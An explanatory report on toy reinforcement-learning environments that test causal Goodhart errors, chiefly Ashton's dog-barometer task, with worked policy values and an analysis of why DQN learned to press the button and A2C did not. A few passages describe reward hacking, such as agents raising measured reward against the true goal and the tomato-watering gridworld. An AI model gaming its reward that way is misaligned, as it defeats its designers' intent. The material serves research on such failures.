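# Toy environments that test whether reinforcement learning algorithms are confounded by simple causal problems

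## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be confounded by a causal problem?

A barometer measures air pressure, which strongly affects the weather, so its reading is a good predictor of rain and sunshine. But pushing the needle up to "fair" does not change the weather. Philosophers use this as a stock example of correlation without causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes it from Richard Jeffrey, who described a falling column of mercury and the storm that follows it in 1969.

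A few artificial intelligence researchers test for this using toy environments, which are simulations small enough that a person can work out the best behaviour by hand and are designed to expose one kind of failure. In these environments, a learning algorithm can set a variable that normally predicts its reward but does not cause it, and the researchers check whether it learns to do so. The clearest example is in Ashton's (2020) *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated dog wants good weather for its walk and can press a button that sets the household barometer to "high". Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem, and only one learned to press the button.

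Understanding that result requires some vocabulary from both reinforcement learning and causal inference, two fields that developed with little contact. Ashton points out that the standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, never explicitly mentions causality.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make decisions by trial and error. At each step, the decision-maker, or agent, receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent receives.

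Rewards often arrive late, so the quantity that matters is the return, the total reward from the present step to the end of the episode (one complete run of the task). Later rewards usually count for less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the return as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

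A value function gives the average return an agent can expect from each situation if it follows a particular policy from there on. Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and favour the actions with the highest estimates. The sum above can be written as G_t = r_t + γ·G_{t+1}, which is this step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step. These algorithms can therefore update their estimate for one step from their estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to finish. This is called bootstrapping, and its weakness is that an error in the later estimate also affects the earlier one.

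All of this works best when the observation contains everything that affects future rewards. Such a problem is fully observable and is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). A chess position is close to the ideal, since a player who can see the board hardly needs to know how the pieces got there. In a partially observable problem (a POMDP), the observation leaves out something that affects future rewards. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each place may call for a different action. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing. State aliasing describes the same problem in terms of the value function. Two situations with different expected future rewards look the same to the agent, so they receive the same value.

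A barometer can confound a learning algorithm. Its needle may point to "high" because the pressure is high or because somebody has just pushed it, and it looks the same in both cases. An agent that sees only the needle therefore assigns both cases the same value.

The textbook remedy is for the agent to keep a record of its past observations and actions and use it to compute a belief state, which is a probability for each possible condition of the hidden world. The best policy depends only on the belief state. But the exact computation is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable" for all but small problems, so practical systems approximate it or do without it. In the barometer example, just remembering whether it had pushed the needle would help the agent a lot.

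### Observing a reading and setting a reading

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The barometer's diagram has three points and two arrows:

reading ← pressure → weather

The reading and the weather correlate, though no arrow joins them, because pressure is a confounder, a common cause of both. In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the statistical pattern this produces, in which the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. Among days with the same pressure, the chance of a storm doesn't depend on the reading.

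An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the causal diagram, this means erasing every arrow into the variable and leaving the others in place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when we set X to x.

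Ashton's settings give a convenient numerical example. Pressure is high half the time. The barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten. High pressure brings sun nine times in ten, and low pressure brings rain nine times in ten. Then:

P(sun | reading = high) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(sun | do(reading = high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The chances of sun under high and low pressure, 0.9 and 0.1, are the same in both lines, but their weights differ. Seeing a high reading raises the probability of high pressure from 0.5 to 0.9, since the barometer is right nine times in ten. Setting the reading to high leaves that probability at 0.5. The chance of sun is then 0.50, the same as on a day when nobody consults the barometer, so setting the reading neither causes sun nor gives the agent any information about it.

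Without interference, the joint probability of the three variables is P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(weather | pressure). The intervention replaces the middle factor with certainty that the reading is "high" and leaves the other two unchanged. A learner that uses the first line of the calculation when it needs the second overrates the push by 0.32.

### Goodhart's law and its causal variant

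Economists and social scientists encountered this kind of error long before anyone wrote a program that could make it. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Around the same time, or perhaps earlier, the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social indicators becoming corrupt as decisions come to depend on them. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

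These sentences cover several different mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant's December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four and illustrated each with height and basketball. Height is the measurable proxy, and basketball skill is usually the goal.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy also selects for noise. A random seven-footer is probably worse at basketball than the best player, who may be 6′3″.
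- **Extremal.** At extreme values the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal correlate, but a push on the proxy does not move the goal. Garrabrant's example swaps the roles: someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with goals of their own learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

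Garrabrant also says that one can recognise the causal variant because it disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it. In the barometer example, a person who goes out on days when the needle is already at "high" gets sun 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a person who moves the needle there.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, subdivided the causal variant by where the intervention acts. It can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, when a teacher drills general test-taking skills, two exam scores that used to move together become less informative about each other. It can also act on an intermediate link in the causal chain from the goal to the proxy, which may raise the proxy without affecting the goal. Finally, it can act on the proxy itself, as when a teacher simply changes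 the grades, which they call metric manipulation. Ashton correctly classifies the dog's button as metric manipulation, since the button changes only the reading.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and they say that the causal kind requires no false belief. For example, a planner who covers a valley with windmills slows the wind there, which makes the wind-speed model that justified building them inaccurate, even if the planner foresaw this. Toy environments test for something narrower, the error of acting on a variable that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. From here on, "causal Goodhart" will mean only that error. The term excludes someone who pushes a barometer's needle for fun and still packs an umbrella, because they break the correlation without making a mistake.

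Garrabrant and Manheim disagreed about how seriously to take this error in machines. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example, and that a system acting in the relevant kind of environment could easily avoid the problem. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim argued that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people normally appreciate. Ashton's dog is a small example of the kind Garrabrant could not think of. It does not include other people reacting to the target, which Garrabrant thought was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. If an algorithm goes wrong in the dog's world, the cause is therefore how it learns and what it can see.

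### An agent that errs and an agent that cheats

Much of the writing on AI uses Goodhart's law for a different failure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function itself as the proxy. The designer has a true objective but can only write down an approximation to it, and the agent trains on that approximation. As training pressure increases, the agent's performance on the true objective may improve for a while and then get worse. Across thousands of small, randomly generated problems, this drop occurred in 19.3% of the experiments. The agents' measured reward kept rising even as their performance on the true objective fell, so they were not mistaken about how to increase their own reward. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designer did not intend.

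Karwowski and colleagues cite Ashton's paper as earlier work showing that reinforcement learning can be susceptible to "Goodharting". Ashton's example differs from other cases of Goodharting in who loses, because its reward function is correct. The dog's reward depends on the actual weather during the walk, so when it presses the button and walks out into the rain, the dog itself gets the low reward.

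The two failures can look similar from outside, as a small change to the numbers above shows. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a walk in the sun and −1 for a walk in the rain. It averages 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 if it walks out after a high reading on an untouched needle, but 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if it pushed the needle first. An agent that pushes the needle and then leaves, because it gives a pushed needle the same value as an untouched one, has made a causal error that lowers its own return.

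Now suppose a careless designer, who also wants sunny walks, gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the barometer reads "high" at departure. Pushing the needle gets this reward every time, so no policy can do better. The agent behaves just as before, but this time it is hacking its reward. The tomato-watering gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent can make its tomatoes look watered without watering them, is an example of this second case.

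Causal errors and reward hacking need different fixes. Better learning can, at least in principle, correct a causal error, because the agent's experience already includes the lower-than-expected rewards that would correct it. Better learning makes reward hacking worse, so the designer has to fix the reward instead. When an agent is found manipulating a predictor, the first thing to check is therefore whether its measured return is higher or lower than it would be if it left the predictor alone.

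*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The mistaken agent's push is useless on its own, since the chance of sun is 0.5 with or without it. The harm comes when the agent then dresses for sunshine because of a reading that its own push has made uninformative.

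### Two senses of "confounded"

Ashton asks whether reinforcement learning methods are "easily confounded by simple causal problems", using "confounded" in its everyday sense of baffled or misled. More precisely, an algorithm is confounded by a toy environment if the policy it settles on manipulates the predictor, even though another policy using the same observations would earn a higher return.

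Statisticians use the word more strictly. For them the effect of an action on an outcome is confounded when the two share a common cause that the learner does not observe. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a clinic. Physicians there give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. A happens to be the better treatment, but old age is bad for recovery, and the patients' ages are missing from the data. With one choice of the example's free parameter, the records look like this:

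| | Recovery among patients who received it | Recovery if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 37.5% | 30% |

A program that learned only from the records would wrongly recommend B, because age influenced both the physicians' choice and the outcome, and the program had no data on age.

Barometers can produce strict confounding too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the true pressure and then sets the dial by hand to match it. The dial remains correlated with the weather, even though it has no effect on it. To test whether the dial has any effect, the experimenter must choose its position independently of the pressure, for instance with a randomising device.

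Ashton's dog is in neither of these positions. Pressure does confound the reading and the weather, but the dog cannot see the pressure, and pressure can affect the dog's actions only through things the dog observes, such as the reading. Given those observations, no hidden common cause links the dog's action to the outcome. The dog lacks information about the state of the world, including whether it has just pressed the button, so its problem is one of partial observability. Ashton notes that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim had already insisted on distinguishing the two kinds of problem.

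In this report, "confounded" loosely describes an algorithm or agent misled by a correlation, except in references to strict or unobserved confounding. The strict sense matters mainly when a program learns from records of someone else's choices, such as a doctor's treatment decisions, because that person may have known something the records leave out.

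## How does the dog barometer environment work, and what is the best policy in it?

The environment simulates a dog in a Scottish house that wants to go for a walk. The dog likes to wear its smart coat in the rain and go without it in the sun, and it has to choose before it leaves. Ashton got the idea of using a barometer from a lecture by Ricardo Silva at University College London.

### What the dog sees, does and earns

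In each discrete time period, the pressure is high or low, the barometer reads high or low, and the weather is sunny or rainy. The dog sees the barometer and, through a window, the current weather, but not the pressure.

The barometer reports the current period's pressure. High pressure tends to bring sun in the next period, and low pressure tends to bring rain. Both links hold nine times in ten, as in the earlier calculation. A dog that leaves now walks in the next period's weather, which depends on the current pressure. The barometer measures that pressure, while the window only shows the effect of the previous period's pressure.

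Ashton's text mistakenly gives low pressure the value 1, which elsewhere means high pressure, and one caption wrongly links the barometer reading to the previous period's pressure. The tables and the system's equation are correct. The timing matters because a barometer that lagged by a period would sometimes be useless to the dog.

In each period the dog chooses one of four actions:

- wait in the house
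- press the button, which makes the barometer read high in the next period whatever the pressure is
- put on the coat and leave
- leave without the coat

Leaving ends the episode, and the dog then receives one of these rewards:

| | Rain on the walk | Sun on the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting and pressing each carry a penalty of 1. Ashton describes this penalty as optional and includes it because learning algorithms often perform poorly when rewards are rare. The discount factor is 0.95. At the start of an episode, high and low pressure are equally likely.

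Ashton models this as a fully observable Markov decision process, but admits in a footnote that a partially observable one would be a better model because the pressure is hidden. The choice is deliberate because the paper is about what happens when someone applies a standard algorithm naively, and a naive user would treat whatever the dog can see as the complete state.

### What the button does to the causal diagram

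Let P, B and W stand for pressure, barometer reading and weather, and A for the dog's action. If the dog stays in, the next period's variables follow this rule:

P(P_t, B_t, W_t | previous period) = P(P_t | P_{t−1}) × P(B_t | P_t, A_{t−1}) × P(W_t | P_{t−1})

Each factor corresponds to the arrows into one variable. The pressure depends on the previous pressure, the reading depends on the current pressure and the dog's last action, and the weather depends on the previous pressure. No arrow runs from the reading to the weather or from the button to the pressure.

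The middle factor contains the whole trap:

| Dog's last action | Chance of a high reading if pressure is low | Chance of a high reading if pressure is high |
|---|---|---|
| Anything but a press | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Press | 1 | 1 |

Without a press, a high reading is nine times as likely under high pressure as under low pressure, so it is good evidence of high pressure. It stops being evidence after a press, which makes the reading high whatever the pressure is.

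Ashton compares the press to an atomic intervention, which fixes a variable at a constant value. The press cuts the arrow from P_t to B_t, but only for one period. If the dog presses once and then waits, the next reading is genuine again.

### The best policy when pressure has no memory

In the simpler of Ashton's two experiments, each period's pressure is an independent coin toss. The weather in the window then gives no information about the walk, so only the barometer matters.

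The values below are calculated from the published parameters. Ashton reports average scores for trained dogs but does not derive each policy's expected score.

Suppose the chance of sun on the walk is p. Leaving without a coat is worth 8p − 8(1 − p), or 16p − 8. Leaving with a coat is worth −8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 12p. The two are equal at p = 3/7, so the dog should take the coat only if the chance of sun is below about 43%. Using the chances of sun worked out earlier for a genuine and a forced reading:

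| What the dog is looking at | Chance of sun | Leave without coat | Leave with coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading, untouched | 0.82 | 5.12 | −5.84 |
| Low reading, untouched | 0.18 | −5.12 | 1.84 |
| High reading after a press | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |

The same coatless walk is worth 5.12 after an untouched high reading and nothing after a forced one.

Three policies are worth comparing. The totals here ignore the discount factor, because Ashton's measured averages match undiscounted totals.

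One policy is for the dog to leave at once, wearing a coat only if the barometer reading is low. High and low readings are equally likely, so this policy earns 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × 1.84 = 3.48 on average.

**Wait for a high reading.** The dog leaves without a coat when the reading is high and otherwise waits. Call the value of this policy V. Half the time the dog leaves immediately and earns 5.12. The other half it pays 1 and is back where it started, with V still to come:

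V = 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1 + V)

The solution is V = 4.12. On average the dog waits once before it gets a high reading, so it earns the value of a good walk minus 1.

Under the **press when low** policy, the dog leaves without a coat when the reading is high and otherwise presses the button. Pressing makes the reading high, so the dog then leaves without a coat. The expected reward is 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = 2.06.

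Waiting for a high reading is the best policy, and pressing earns exactly half as much. The two calculations differ only after the reward of 1, when a dog that waited gets another chance at a game worth 4.12 and a dog that pressed gets a walk worth 0. Pressing is also worse than putting on the coat and going out in what is probably rain, which would have earned 1.84 immediately.

The discount factor lowers the value of waiting to about 3.92 but doesn't change the ranking of the three policies. The penalty for waiting matters more, because if it were above 1.64, waiting for a high reading would earn less than dressing by the reading.

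No penalty for waiting could make the button worth pressing, though. Pressing carries the same penalty as waiting, and neither affects the pressure or the weather. They differ only in the next period's barometer reading, which is genuine after waiting and fake after pressing. A dog that waited could ignore the barometer, do whatever it would have done after pressing, and get just as much reward. By using the reading, it might get more. This argument doesn't depend on the rewards or the barometer's accuracy, so an agent that understood the causal diagram could rule out the button without doing any arithmetic.

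### What the dog could earn if it saw the pressure

Ashton also trained dogs that could see the pressure directly, as a baseline. High pressure gives a 0.9 chance of sun, so a walk without the coat has an expected reward of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4. Under low pressure, a walk in the coat has an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.8.

Waiting for high pressure therefore earns 6.4 − 1 = 5.4, and dressing by the pressure earns (6.4 + 2.8) / 2 = 4.6, so waiting is still best. When pressure is hidden, the dog can earn at most 4.12, so the barometer's errors reduce its reward by 1.28 per episode.

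The baseline is useful because it differs only in letting the dog see the pressure. Pressing the button still reduces the reward by 1, but the dog no longer needs the barometer. If an algorithm pressed the button even then, that would suggest it had failed to learn the task at all. If it presses the button only when the pressure is hidden, the missing information is probably the cause.

### When pressure persists

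In the other experiment, pressure stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Everything else is unchanged, but the window is now useful.

Sun in the window means that the previous period's pressure was high with probability 0.9. High pressure tends to continue, so the current pressure is high with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The chance of sun on the walk is then 0.66, before the dog looks at the barometer. The window is a weaker indicator than the barometer, but the dog can't make it misleading because no button changes the weather.

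Combining the two indicators gives four situations at the start of an episode:

| Barometer | Window | How often | Chance of sun on the walk | Best way to leave now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sun | 33% | 0.86 | No coat | 5.82 |
| High | Rain | 17% | 0.74 | No coat | 3.76 |
| Low | Sun | 17% | 0.26 | Coat | 0.82 |
| Low | Rain | 33% | 0.14 | Coat | 2.36 |

The best way to leave is still to dress according to the barometer, which still earns 3.48 on average. Persistence makes no difference to a dog that leaves in the first period.

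When the pressure tends to persist, waiting is much less valuable to the dog. After a low reading, the pressure is probably low and will probably stay low, so the chance that the next reading is high drops from 0.5 to 0.34. A high reading is also weaker evidence of sun when it follows a low one, and the chance of sun is then about 0.74 instead of 0.82. The value of always waiting for a high reading falls from 4.12 to 2.80, which is worse than going out straight away.

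Under the policy that Ashton identifies as optimal, the agent waits only when the barometer is low but the sun is shining. The two indicators disagree then, so the barometer may well be wrong, and leaving in the coat is risky because wearing it in the sun carries a penalty of 8. Leaving in the coat is worth 0.82, while waiting one period and then following the same policy is worth about 2.07. When the barometer is low and it's raining, leaving is better, at 2.36 compared with 1.72 for waiting. Waiting only when the barometer is low and the sun is out raises the average from 3.48 to 3.69.

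Pressing the button does much worse than before. A dog that presses when the reading is low does so when the pressure is probably low. By the next period the pressure is high with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the chance of sun on the walk is 0.34. The dog sees a high reading, leaves its coat at home, and can expect to earn −2.56. The whole policy is worth

0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1 − 2.56) = 0.78

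When pressure had no memory, a forced high reading was uninformative. Here the dog forces the reading high precisely when rain is likely, so under this policy a forced high reading is a sign of rain. A dog that remembered the earlier low reading, or looked out of the window, could still partly predict the weather. Ashton's claim that the press makes inference about the pressure impossible is therefore true only of inference from the forced reading.

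The undiscounted values for a dog that can't see the pressure are:

| Policy | Pressure without memory | Persistent pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the reading is high, then leave without a coat | 4.12 | 2.80 |
| Leave at once, dressed by the reading | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Wait only if the reading is low but it's sunny, otherwise leave dressed by the reading | 3.66 | 3.69 |
| Press if the reading is low, leave without a coat if it is high | 2.06 | 0.78 |

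Persistence also changes the baseline with visible pressure. When the pressure is low, a dog now has to wait four periods on average for it to rise. It therefore earns 4.4 overall by waiting for high pressure and 4.6 by leaving at once and dressing according to the pressure, so leaving at once is the best policy.

### What the dog would need to observe

To tell a genuine high reading from a forced one, the dog needs to know its own last action. The standard theory of partially observable problems builds this in. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe an agent with a component called a state estimator. It takes the agent's previous belief about the hidden state, its most recent action and its newest observation, and works out an updated belief by Bayes' rule:

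new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

Here s is the old hidden state and s′ the new one. The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, and the factor before it weights that state by how well it fits the observation. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses a version of the same update in which the observation again depends on the most recent action.

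When pressure has no memory and the reading is high, this formula gives the dog the two probabilities of high pressure worked out earlier, 0.9 if its last action was to wait and 0.5 if it was to press. The calculation needs no special rule for interventions, because the last action determines which row of the barometer's table to use. Cassandra and colleagues point out that an agent that updates its beliefs this way can't purposely delude itself into believing that it is in a good state, for example by pressing the button to convince itself that the weather is good.

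When pressure is independent from one step to the next, the reading and the last action together contain everything the dog can know about its walk, so adding the last action to what the dog sees would turn the task into a Markov decision process. Ashton suggests that adding past states and actions may solve the problem, but doubts that this would work in realistic tasks, where the effects of an action can last arbitrarily long. Persistent pressure shows the difficulty on a small scale. The chance of sun after a press is 0.34 if the previous reading was low and 0.66 if it was high, so the dog would also want to remember what the barometer showed before it pressed. Earlier readings carry some information too, but less the older they are.

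The dog can still behave well without memory. The policy "leave if the reading is high, otherwise wait" uses only the current barometer reading, and when pressure doesn't depend on its past values, no other policy beats it, even one that uses memory. A dog that follows this policy never presses the button, so every high reading it sees is genuine. Cassandra and colleagues warn that in other environments, even the best policy that treats observations as the true state can perform arbitrarily badly.

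The missing information causes problems while the dog is still learning. A learner that tries every action will sometimes press the button, so it has to give the same value to genuine and forced high readings. For a coatless walk, that value is between 0 and 5.12, depending on how many of the high readings it has seen were forced.

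## Why did one algorithm press the button while another did not?

Ashton trained the dog with DQN (deep Q-network) and A2C (advantage actor-critic), using the default settings in Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learned to press the button and A2C did not. The algorithms differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this experiment alone which difference was responsible.

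### How the two algorithms learn

DQN learns a number Q(o, a) for each observation o and action a. This is its estimate of the return if the dog sees o, does a, and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. A neural network computes the numbers, and training repeats four steps:

1. The dog takes the action with the highest Q, or sometimes a random one. The chance of a random action falls from 100% to 5% over the first tenth of training.
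2. The program stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer, which has room for a million such transitions.
3. After every fourth action, it draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each one: r + γ · max Q(o′, a′), where o′ is the next observation. If the dog has left the house, the target is just r.
4. It adjusts the network to move each Q(o, a) towards its target.

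DQN bootstraps at every step because its target uses only one real reward and relies on the network's own estimates for later rewards. It is also off-policy, because it learns from transitions that older policies produced.

When the dog presses the button and then goes out, the buffer stores two separate transitions. The first records a low reading, a press, a reward of −1 and the high reading that follows. The second records a high reading, a departure without the coat, and a reward of 8 or −8. Nothing in the second transition shows that the dog had just pressed the button.

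A2C has an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of each observation. In Stable-Baselines3's source code, A2C runs the current policy for five steps at a time by default. For each step, it adds up the discounted rewards the dog received from then on, including the critic's estimate of later rewards only if the episode is still running when the five steps end. It then subtracts the critic's estimate for the observation at that step. The actor makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. A2C then discards the five steps and collects new ones, so it is on-policy and needs no replay buffer.

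If an A2C dog presses the button and then gets soaked, the −8 reward usually discourages both pressing the button and leaving. In DQN, the −8 discourages only leaving without a coat when the reading is high.

### What the trained dogs did

Ashton trained each algorithm ten times in each condition, for 100,000 episodes with DQN and 20,000 with A2C, then evaluated the resulting policies over 10,000 episodes. DQN got more training because it learns less efficiently. The episode counts may be step counts, since the Stable-Baselines3 documentation for A2C measures training length in environment steps.

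The last column below gives the undiscounted values calculated from the published parameters, averaged over the policies that Ashton counted.

| Condition | Algorithm | What the ten dogs learned | Measured mean | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, pressure hidden | DQN | Press when low (10) | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| No memory, pressure hidden | A2C | Wait for a high reading (10) | 4.15 | 4.12 |
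| No memory, pressure visible | DQN | Wait for high pressure (10) | 5.39 | 5.40 |
| No memory, pressure visible | A2C | Wait (7), dress and leave at once (3) | 4.80 | 5.16 |
| Persistent, pressure hidden | DQN | Press when low (8), press unless high and sunny (2) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Persistent, pressure hidden | A2C | Wait only if low but sunny (10) | 3.58 | 3.69 |
| Persistent, pressure visible | DQN | Dress and leave at once (10) | 4.60 | 4.60 |
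| Persistent, pressure visible | A2C | Dress and leave at once (10) | 4.58 | 4.60 |

Most of the measured means are close to the calculated ones, so the dogs were following the policies that Ashton describes. The exception is A2C with visible pressure and no memory. Seven waiting dogs and three that left at once should average 5.16, but Ashton measured 4.80. Swapping the counts gives an average of 4.84, so the two counts are probably in the wrong columns. The table's caption also wrongly lists dressing by the barometer as the best policy. The best policy is waiting for a high reading, as the text and the counts show.

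When the dog could see the pressure, DQN did better than A2C, finding the best policy in every run while A2C missed it in at least three runs out of ten. A2C's default settings include no bonus for continued exploration, which may be why some dogs settled early on a policy that was good but not the best. DQN failed only when the pressure was hidden, but it failed badly. Its dogs earned less than the 3.48 they could have earned by reading the barometer, dressing accordingly and walking out of the door.

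### Ashton's explanation

Ashton suggests two related reasons why DQN pressed the button. DQN's replay buffer doesn't store past actions, so it mixes the good walks that follow genuine high readings with the disappointing ones that follow forced readings. DQN is also off-policy, so what it learns from dogs that didn't press the button also raises its value estimate for dogs that did. A2C learns only about the policy it is currently following. Ashton proposes that this policy "encodes action history", since every high reading is genuine for a dog that never presses.

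That last point correctly describes a dog that has already learned to wait, but it is less clear how the dog learns this. Early in training, an A2C dog also tries the button, and its critic has to assign a single value to genuine and forced high readings. On-policy data mixes the two kinds of reading, as a replay buffer does, whenever the current policy sometimes presses the button.

A competing explanation combines state aliasing with one-step bootstrapping and requires neither replay nor off-policy learning. State aliasing gives the two kinds of high reading the same value, and one-step bootstrapping passes that value back to the button press.

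### Shared values and one-step targets

The following calculation uses the published parameters and is not an experimental finding. It treats Q-values as entries in a table, assumes each one settles at the average of its targets, and starts with the version in which pressure does not depend on its earlier values.

Suppose that a share f of the coatless departures on a high reading came after a press. A genuine high reading is worth 5.12 and a forced one is worth 0, so the shared value is

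Q(high, no coat) = 5.12(1 − f)

When the reading is low, a press costs 1 and always leads to a high reading. With Ashton's discount factor of 0.95, the one-step value of pressing is

Q(low, press) = −1 + 0.95 × 5.12(1 − f)

Putting on the coat and leaving is worth 1.84. Pressing therefore looks better than the coat whenever f is below about 0.42.

Waiting never looks best, whatever f is. Write V(high) and V(low) for the highest Q-value at each reading. Then:

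Q(low, press) = −1 + γ · V(high)

Q(low, wait) = −1 + γ · (½V(high) + ½V(low))

If V(high) is greater than V(low), pressing is better than waiting because it guarantees the more valuable reading. Otherwise, waiting reduces the reward by 1 and leads to a reading that is, on average, no better than the one the dog already has, so the coat is a better choice than waiting. A one-step learner that sees only the barometer and the window therefore can't settle on the best policy.

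One-step learning would move away from the best policy even if it started there. If the dog always waits, every high reading it sees is genuine, so f is 0 and a high reading is worth the full 5.12. One-step learning then values an exploratory press at 3.86 and waiting at 2.73. The same is true of an on-policy learner with no buffer.

The rival explanation therefore accounts for DQN's failure to learn to wait. Whether DQN should press or take the coat depends on f, the fraction of high readings that are forced, which in turn depends on the behavior recorded in the replay buffer. A dog that chooses among its four actions at random takes an average of two steps per episode, with 0.75 genuine high readings and 0.5 forced ones, so f = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A dog that always presses when the reading is low sees equal numbers of genuine and forced high readings, so f = 0.5.

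| Source of the data | f | Value of pressing | Value of the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting policy | 0 | 3.86 | 1.84 |
| Random exploration | 0.4 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Pressing policy | 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.84 |

Under random exploration, pressing looks better than the coat by only 0.08. Once the dog starts pressing, its own disappointing walks push f up and make the coat look better. If it switches to the coat, forced readings become rare, f falls, and the button looks better again. We expect the dog to switch back and forth, with some runs ending on the button and others on the coat.

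Two of the library's default settings slightly favour pressing the button, though neither makes it clearly the better choice. The default discount factor is 0.99, and if Ashton left it there, the threshold for f rises to about 0.44 and pressing leads by 0.20 on random data. DQN also collects 50,000 steps by default before it starts learning. If the dog acts at random during those steps, the buffer starts with f near 0.4. Episodes last only a step or two, so a run of this length never fills the buffer, and the early data stays in it until the end.

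The persistent version is harder to explain with the simple model. With data from random exploration, the model's value for pressing the button when the reading is low and it's raining is 1.7, or 2.0 with the library's discount factor. Its value for putting on the coat is higher, at 2.36. The model therefore predicts that the dog will put on its coat, but all ten DQN dogs pressed the button.

A2C mostly avoids the problem because its returns cover several steps. If the dog presses the button on any of the first four steps of a five-step batch and leaves on the next, the press is credited with the real outcome, which averages −1 for a walk without the coat. Only a press on the fifth step gets its value from the critic. Even if the critic valued a high reading at the full 5.12, the average credit for a press would be about 0, well below the 1.84 for taking the coat. Waiting is worth about 3.1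 once the dog has learned to leave without its coat when the reading is high, so the actor's training favors waiting.

### Earlier work on learning without memory

Researchers had studied this weakness of one-step learning long before Ashton's paper, though without causal diagrams. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved that Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, still converges when it treats observations as complete states, provided the agent keeps to one fixed exploratory policy. The values it converges to depend on that policy, because the policy determines how often each hidden state lies behind each observation. In a fully observable problem, the final values don't depend on how the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

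They also gave an example that closely resembles the button. Two observations lead, without any reward, to the same third observation, which covers two hidden states. After one of the first two observations, a reward of 2 reliably follows a step later, and after the other it doesn't. One-step learning gives both the same value because its estimates use nothing beyond the third observation, which they share. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages complete returns, gets the values right in problems that end at a goal.

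*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extended the convergence result to learners that add a term such as an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The limit still depends on the policy that gathered the data. In the dog's problem, f is this dependence. But DQN's policy changes during training, so neither theorem applies to it directly.

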